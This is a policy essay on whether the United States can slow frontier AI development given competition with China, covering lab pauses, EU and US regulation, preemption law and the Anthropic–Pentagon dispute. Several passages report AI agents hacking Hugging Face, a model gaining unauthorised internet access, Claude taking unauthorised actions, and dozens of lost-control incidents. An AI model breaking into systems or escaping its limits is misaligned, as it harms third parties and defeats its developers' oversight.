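Arguments about slowing AI usually begin with how far behind China is. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months, which suggests that the United States could slow down by at most that much. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, argue that what matters is how big the gap would be if American companies slowed down, rather than how big it is now.

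If American companies slowed, China would keep its domestic sources of progress but lose some of what it gets from the United States, including training materials bought from American suppliers and the help of American models in Chinese research. Chinese companies also could not distil American models that had not yet been built.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead, both countries are advancing at the same speed, and the leader then halves its speed. If the rival needs nothing from the leader, it gains half a month every month and catches up in a year. Now suppose 60 percent of the rival's progress comes from the leader, and this part also falls by half. The rival then advances at 70 percent of its old speed, with 40 percentage points coming from its own efforts and 30 from the leader. It gains only a fifth of a month every month and needs 30 months to catch up.

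| Share of the rival's progress that comes from the leader | Months to catch up if the leader halves its speed | Months to catch up if the leader stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 12 | 6 |
| 30 percent | 17 | 9 |
| 60 percent | 30 | 15 |
| 90 percent | 120 | 60 |

The last column also gives the extra time the leader can gain for safety work before the rival draws level, which is the same whether the leader stops or goes at half speed. With a 60 percent share, a leader that stops for 15 months delays its own dangerous models by 15 months. If it goes at half speed for 30 months instead, it makes 15 months' worth of progress, so the delay is again 15 months.

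Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "even an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. With a six-month lead and no agreement with China, his plan could gain an extra year only if at least roughly half of Chinese progress came from the United States, and two years only if at least roughly three quarters did.

Nobody has measured the real share, and not all of it would fall when American progress slowed. Smugglers could keep bringing in chips, and Chinese companies could spend months learning from models that American companies had already released. If the American contribution took six months to start falling, the rival in the 60 percent example would catch up after 21 months instead of 30. But a follower has fewer solved problems to copy as it gets close to the leader, so its own efforts may bring slower progress.

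The example also assumes that the two countries would advance equally fast at full speed. Parrack (2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*) argues that the United States could make up lost ground because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. This is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed does grow with the square root of compute, a laboratory needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

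A slower American pace would also leave more compute for other uses. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much. It could use this for safety work or for running AI throughout the economy and the armed forces.

Parrack considers the objection that America's lead in compute would be smaller if China pooled its compute and American companies did not. If five companies split American compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times China's total. Parrack also counts time to protect models from theft and copying as one of the main benefits of slowing down.

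Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks compute and better security will not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

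Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree mostly about how much time safety requires. If it requires one year, the United States might be able to slow down alone. If it requires five, then according to the table, the United States could do so only if about 90 percent of China's progress depends on American progress, which is hard to believe when China has so many capable AI companies.

### What company pauses have cost so far

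Several American companies slowed parts of their work in 2026, though no law required it. OpenAI described a two-week training pause in August, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. A research model had gained limited internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

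Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work. Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing down but not stopping.

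Accidents forced these pauses, so caution did not cause all of the lost time. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company that worked more slowly and avoided such accidents might lose no time overall.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

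The AI Futures Project's model gives a much smaller figure for the effect on AI progress. Lifland reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, and researchers can use what they learn when the training run starts.

Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. A company that releases its model six weeks late may lose customers to another American company, even if AI as a whole reaches a dangerous level only three days later. The three days matter more for competition with China, and they are less than 2 percent of a six-month lead. A delay that short doesn't threaten the American position, but it also gives anyone outside Anthropic very little extra time. Most of the value of holding back the model therefore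 depends on what Anthropic does to its security and the model during the six weeks.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier, during which it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. If AI needed six more generations to reach the critical level, as Häggström supposes, the waits would total 12 weeks. The actual delay could be shorter, because researchers would keep using the previous model.

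Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Lifland's group estimated how much waits of different lengths would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

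These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, which assume that companies apply the waiting period for as long as rapid progress lasts. The forecasts for the longer wait also assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Even so, the delay to either milestone would be shorter than American companies' lead, which Wang thinks is six to nine months. If these estimates are right, the United States could adopt the longer waiting period alone without falling behind, but it would lose much of its lead if China did not slow down at all.

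China did not catch up during the autumn pauses. Its best model fell further behind on the Artificial Analysis index between early November and early December. That doesn't prove the pauses were harmless, because many of the models that companies released in those weeks were probably trained before the pauses began.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". A company can end a voluntary pause whenever a competitor alarms it, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much work has stopped. Amodei's proposal to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees would help them check.

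### Rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union has postponed an important part of its broad AI law, the AI Act of 2024. The law imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps to choose job applicants or decide who gets a loan. These duties were to start in August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, according to *The National Law Review*.

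The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late and many member states had not set up enforcement authorities. It also presented the change as part of a wider effort to cut companies' costs and make Europe more competitive. In July 2025 a Commission spokesman had said there would be no pause. In September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's economic decline relative to the United States and China, called for one. The standards were already late in July, so their lateness alone does not explain why the Commission had changed its mind by November.

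Rivalry probably contributed to the postponement. The better argument for delay was that European hospitals, banks and manufacturers might adopt AI more slowly than their foreign competitors, not that the EU would lose a lead in frontier AI, which it does not have. The high-risk duties also put European companies at no obvious disadvantage at home, since they apply to American and Chinese companies that sell there too.

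Competition has delayed one part of the EU's AI law but has not stopped the EU from enforcing its rules for the most capable models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI.

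The United States has relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Leading companies signed a set of them, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

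An auditor need not slow a company down much, so people who want to win the race can easily support the accord. The accord also covers most of the leading American developers, which makes each less afraid that the others will skip the work. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company under pressure could do the least that the wording allows.

Trump's position changed somewhat during the autumn. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. The first statement leaves room for any rule that would delay the United States by less than its lead over China. The second rules out strong regulation however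 small the delay, so rivalry with other states cannot be his only reason for opposing it.

### What China is doing

China also regulates AI, though American opponents of regulation sometimes talk as if it didn't. Since August 2023, companies there have had to put many public chatbots through a government security assessment before launch. Much of the assessment is about controlling political speech, but it still takes companies time. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the Chinese news site ifeng reported.

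Some official concern now goes beyond censorship. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could make complex hacking easier and named Claude and GPT as examples, according to ABC News. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

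China's leaders also want to accelerate AI development and depend less on foreign technology, and a law that sets safety standards need not limit how capable models become. There is better evidence that the Chinese government has not organised a race to superintelligence than that it is slowing down. According to Brookings, its main national programmes aim at wide use of AI. Rendall and colleagues do not see the secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

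Chinese companies are more ambitious than that suggests. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that the company was working towards artificial superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder has long described AGI as the company's goal. The government could decide to back them. Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe the United States is racing.

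China could also be racing in secret. In the 1970s the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons while building an industry to make them, so Chinese statements about AI safety prove little by themselves. But a secret programme to overtake the United States in AI would need enormous numbers of chips and a lot of electricity. Satellites can photograph data centres, and China's known shortage of compute makes a huge hidden programme unlikely. A small team with a much more efficient way to train models would be harder to detect.

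American proposals to slow down have not yet persuaded Beijing to join. In his September essay, Amodei called for international coordination but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry responded with hostility (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can use such restrictions to hold China back while taking reasonable precautions at home. The restrictions could give American companies more time, but a Chinese official could reasonably see the whole plan as an attempt to keep China behind, which would make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate.

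The two governments have at least agreed to talk about accidents. Around Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help if one country lost control of a system that could harm the other, but it would not let either country check how fast the other was developing AI.

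## Can states, cities and companies hold rules against a national government?

Even if a national government rejects strict rules, a state, city or company inside the country may have made some. In the United States, California and New York have written the main laws on frontier model safety, and Anthropic has refused to let the armed forces use its models for two purposes.

Rules made by states, cities and companies can fail in three ways. A court can strike them down, the people they cover can avoid them by moving or dealing with someone else, or whoever made them can weaken or abandon them under pressure. The national government needs a legal argument to win in court, but only money or influence to apply pressure. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then postponed its start from February to June 2026 after companies objected, although no court had ruled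 against it.

### When federal law overrides state law

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it, which is called federal preemption. Preemption is express when Congress says in a statute that states may not regulate something. If Congress has said nothing, a court can still find field preemption, meaning federal rules cover a subject so fully that they leave no room for state ones. A court can also find conflict preemption, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do.

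If Congress required AI companies to report accidents to the federal government within 30 days, and a state required its own report within 15, a company could obey both laws, so they would not directly conflict. But if Congress had promised to keep the reports secret so that companies would be frank, a state law requiring companies to publish them might obstruct that purpose.

A president can override a state law only with a statute, an agency rule that a statute authorises, or a power that comes directly from the Constitution. Presidents have unusually broad constitutional powers in foreign affairs, so the argument from competition with China could matter in court as well as in politics.

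### State laws that touch foreign policy

In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down an Oregon law that let foreigners inherit property from people in the state only if their own government would let them keep the inheritance and gave Americans similar rights. No federal law or treaty clearly forbade this, and the Justice Department said that it did not unduly interfere with foreign relations. But in applying the law, Oregon's judges had begun to pass judgment on communist governments, and the Court held that this was the federal government's business.

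In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that largely barred state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, whose military government was abusing human rights. Three months after Massachusetts passed the law, Congress passed its own sanctions and let the president tighten or relax them. The Court ruled that the state law obstructed this plan because the president could not offer to lift the state's restrictions.

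The decision most useful to a president is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003). California required insurers to disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors collect on them. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a voluntary fund would handle such claims. The agreement had no clause overriding state law, but the Court ruled 5–4 that California's law interfered with the president's foreign policy.

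A federal government lawyer could argue from *Garamendi* that staying ahead of China is also foreign policy, and that state AI laws interfere with it. The argument is weak at present because Clinton had signed agreements with other governments in that case, while here there is only a general wish to win a race. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court refused to let President Bush order state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice, and described the power it had recognised in *Garamendi* as narrow. A law on how companies test their models also doesn't ask state officials to judge a foreign government. The argument would be much stronger if the United States and China signed an agreement on AI safety and a state law contradicted it. State rules aimed at China itself are also more vulnerable to the argument. Texas and New York, for example, barred the Chinese chatbot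 DeepSeek from government devices in 2025, though they can say that they were protecting their own data.

### The nuclear plants California did not build

The reason a state gives for a rule can determine whether the rule survives. In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their most radioactive waste. Two electricity companies sued, pointing out that the Atomic Energy Act gives the federal government control of nuclear safety.

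In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court agreed that a state could not ban nuclear plants on safety grounds. But Congress had left states to decide whether they needed more electricity and what it should cost. California argued that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down, leaving customers to cover the costs. The Court accepted this economic reason and declined to investigate whether the state had another motive. It upheld the ban, even though Congress had wanted to encourage nuclear power, and nobody has started building a commercial nuclear plant in California since.

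AI has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act, so states can still say openly that their laws are about safety. If Congress took over the regulation of AI safety and left other matters to the states, a state might try California's method and justify its rules on economic grounds, such as the cost of accidents or the price of electricity for data centres.

### Recombinant DNA in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated a new technology even though a city has less legal power than a state and a company can leave it by moving a few miles. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from different organisms. Some scientists warned that it might create dangerous new microbes. That July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, which it extended while a board of local residents, none of whom did such research,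 studied the question.

The board concluded that the work could go ahead with precautions. In February 1977 the council made the National Institutes of Health's safety guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including private ones that the guidelines did not otherwise cover. It also added some requirements and set up a local committee to oversee them.

The fear faded as years of experiments produced no disaster, but the city kept its rules and extended them to commercial production in 1981. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, opened laboratories there soon afterwards, and Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of the industry. The rules may have helped, because companies knew what was required of them and that the city had already debated the risks. But companies mainly wanted to be near Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so the case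 shows only that the rules did not drive them away.

The rules were also close to those that federally funded laboratories followed everywhere, so laboratories would have gained little by leaving. Some work did move where the restrictions were tighter. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took an experiment on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory, because American guidelines required the highest level of containment, which Cambridge did not allow. The experiment failed, and a rival team working with the company Genentech made human insulin first, using synthetic DNA that the guidelines did not restrict.

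### The California effect

Companies sometimes follow a state's rule everywhere rather than stop selling in that state. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect", after California's strict limits on car exhaust. The effect depends on the state's market being too large to give up and the product being costly to make in two versions.

Suppose a car maker sells 100,000 cars a year, 12,000 of them in California, and earns $2,000 on each. California requires a filter that costs $100 a car, and making two versions would cost an extra $10 million a year.

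| What the company does | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Fits the filter to every car | $10 million |
| Makes two versions | $11.2 million |
| Stops selling in California | $24 million |

The company fits the filter everywhere. If making two versions cost only an extra $1 million, it would make both, and the rule would affect only cars sold in California. If the rule came from a small city that bought 100 of its cars, the company would stop selling there and lose $200,000.

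The national government can override state rules. California could set its own exhaust limits only because Congress exempted it in 1967, and in June 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling its permission to phase out new petrol cars. Where Congress has not acted, companies have had trouble persuading courts to overturn state rules. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

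The conditions for a California effect hold for some AI rules but not others. Nobody would train a separate frontier model for California, so a rule on how a developer tests or secures its models changes the developer's practices everywhere. A published safety plan can also be read anywhere. But a rule that a chatbot must remind users it isn't human need not have any effect outside the state, because a company can show the reminder only to users there.

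### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly what 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do in a year. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must cover the security of model weights and the dangers of using models inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

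Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law doesn't require a licence or let officials stop a release. It also overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a Californian city could not now set its own safety rules for frontier AI as Cambridge did for DNA research.

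New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws are weaker than earlier versions. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and to pay for outside audits. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53. State officials weakened these rules because of industry lobbying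 and fear of driving companies away, before any court could do so. But the changes also gave companies two similar laws to follow instead of two very different ones.

### Washington's attempts to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said a patchwork of state rules would help China. Many state officials objected, including Republican governors and attorneys general. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. An attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

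On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It described the country as in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order set up a group of Justice Department lawyers to sue states and told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. The order also asked two federal agencies to consider whether their own powers could override state rules, and asked for a bill that would override them, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

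The order repealed no state law. To block one, the Justice Department has to persuade a judge that it violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law, and the pork decision makes the constitutional argument harder. The government can withhold money only on conditions that Congress has allowed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). EPIC is right about the order, but Congress can give an agency the power to override state law, and the dispute is over whether it has done so for AI.

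Even without a lawsuit, the order can pressure states. A state that depends on broadband money may drop a bill rather than spend years in court finding out whether the threat was legal.

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal law. It would override state laws on AI development for three years (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026), probably including much of SB 53, which is about how companies develop models. A safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

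Congress had not passed a general AI law by early December. The main court fight is over Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls the test case. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue after the Democrats' gains in the November elections, but thinks the new Congress could produce a national standard.

### One national rule or many state rules

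The best argument for a single national rule begins with representation. If companies follow California's rules everywhere, the roughly 88 percent of Americans who live in other states are subject to a policy they had no vote on. The federal government also has the classified intelligence and weapons scientists it needs to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Only it can negotiate with China, and it would have more to offer if it controlled American rules. Complying with fifty different laws would also cost companies more than complying with one, and the smallest companies would find that hardest to afford.

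Opponents of state laws also argue that the time and money spent complying with fifty of them would help China catch up. As with national rules, this depends on how much time companies lose. SB 53 requires documents and reports that the largest developers mostly produced already, and Anthropic supported the bill. It is hard to see how these requirements could use up a lead of several months. But a single state law that made developers wait half a year for permission to train a model could use up most of the country's lead.

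The best argument for state rules is that Congress has repeatedly failed to write national ones. A state can act soon after an accident, and if its law works badly, other states can avoid the mistake. It is also harder for companies to capture several regulators than one. If the federal government depends on AI companies to beat China, it may hesitate to punish them, and a state attorney general can then act instead. The patchwork of state laws has so far been less chaotic than critics feared, because New York deliberately moved its law closer to California's.

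These arguments conflict less than they seem to. The arguments for a national rule support replacing state laws with a federal law that serves the same purpose. They give much less support to the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, while disclosing only 27 publicly (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

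Bonta relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance, which covers harm to rights shared by a whole community. Both are much older than SB 53, which makes companies report a loss of control if it kills or injures someone, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. That requirement may not cover an attack that hurt nobody, but a company can be a public nuisance without injuring anyone.

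The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also asks for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total at most $400,000. But courts can count violations in other ways. In a case about pelvic implants, they counted individual misleading communications, and Johnson & Johnson had to pay about $302 million.

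OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That might be a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public.

A court order about how OpenAI tests its models would affect the company's work for customers everywhere, as a California law would. The suit may also be harder for Congress to block, because a federal law that overrode only state AI laws might leave general fraud and nuisance laws in force, unless Congress wrote it to cover them too.

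### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company cannot make law, but it can set conditions for using its products. Anthropic's contracts let American defence agencies use Claude for work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI kills without a human making the decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of stopping it.

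In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance laws did not account for what AI could do. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in emergencies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

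Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It rested on two laws, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
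|---|---|---|
| **Law** | A defence procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **What counts as a risk** | That "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | That any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Ruling** | 27 August 2026: illegal | 25 September 2026: legal, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond first. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which an official said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Two days after signing it, the same official emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote "I think we are very close here". Lin also ruled that Hegseth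 had no authority to forbid military suppliers from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority at the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon more deference on national security and read the 2018 law broadly. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean controlling something skilfully, even without bad intent. Under that reading, a supplier that openly limits how its product is used could be a risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for hostile acts carried out by deception.

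The difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement. An American supplier is easier to count as "any person" than as "an adversary", but both courts were considering the same dispute, and the appeals court also found that the Pentagon had stayed within the Constitution.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who supported the Pentagon in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Elected leaders answer to voters for how the country fights, and Amodei does not. That difference is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do, but a much weaker reason to stop other agencies and companies from buying from Anthropic, especially since Anthropic could not switch off or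 alter a model once the Pentagon had it.

The D.C. Circuit's decision still stands. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks they will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban. Anthropic had told her that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

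Anthropic has kept its terms, and no court has ordered it to change them. But the Pentagon can avoid them by using other models. Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. OpenAI said its agreement included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published. Anthropic's rule therefore limits the military's use of Claude but not of other models. It would apply more broadly only if the other leading developers adopted it or Congress made it law.

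Anthropic yielded more easily to competition than to the Pentagon. In the week of Hegseth's ultimatum, it dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safety measures were good enough. One of its reasons was that competitors had not made the same promise.
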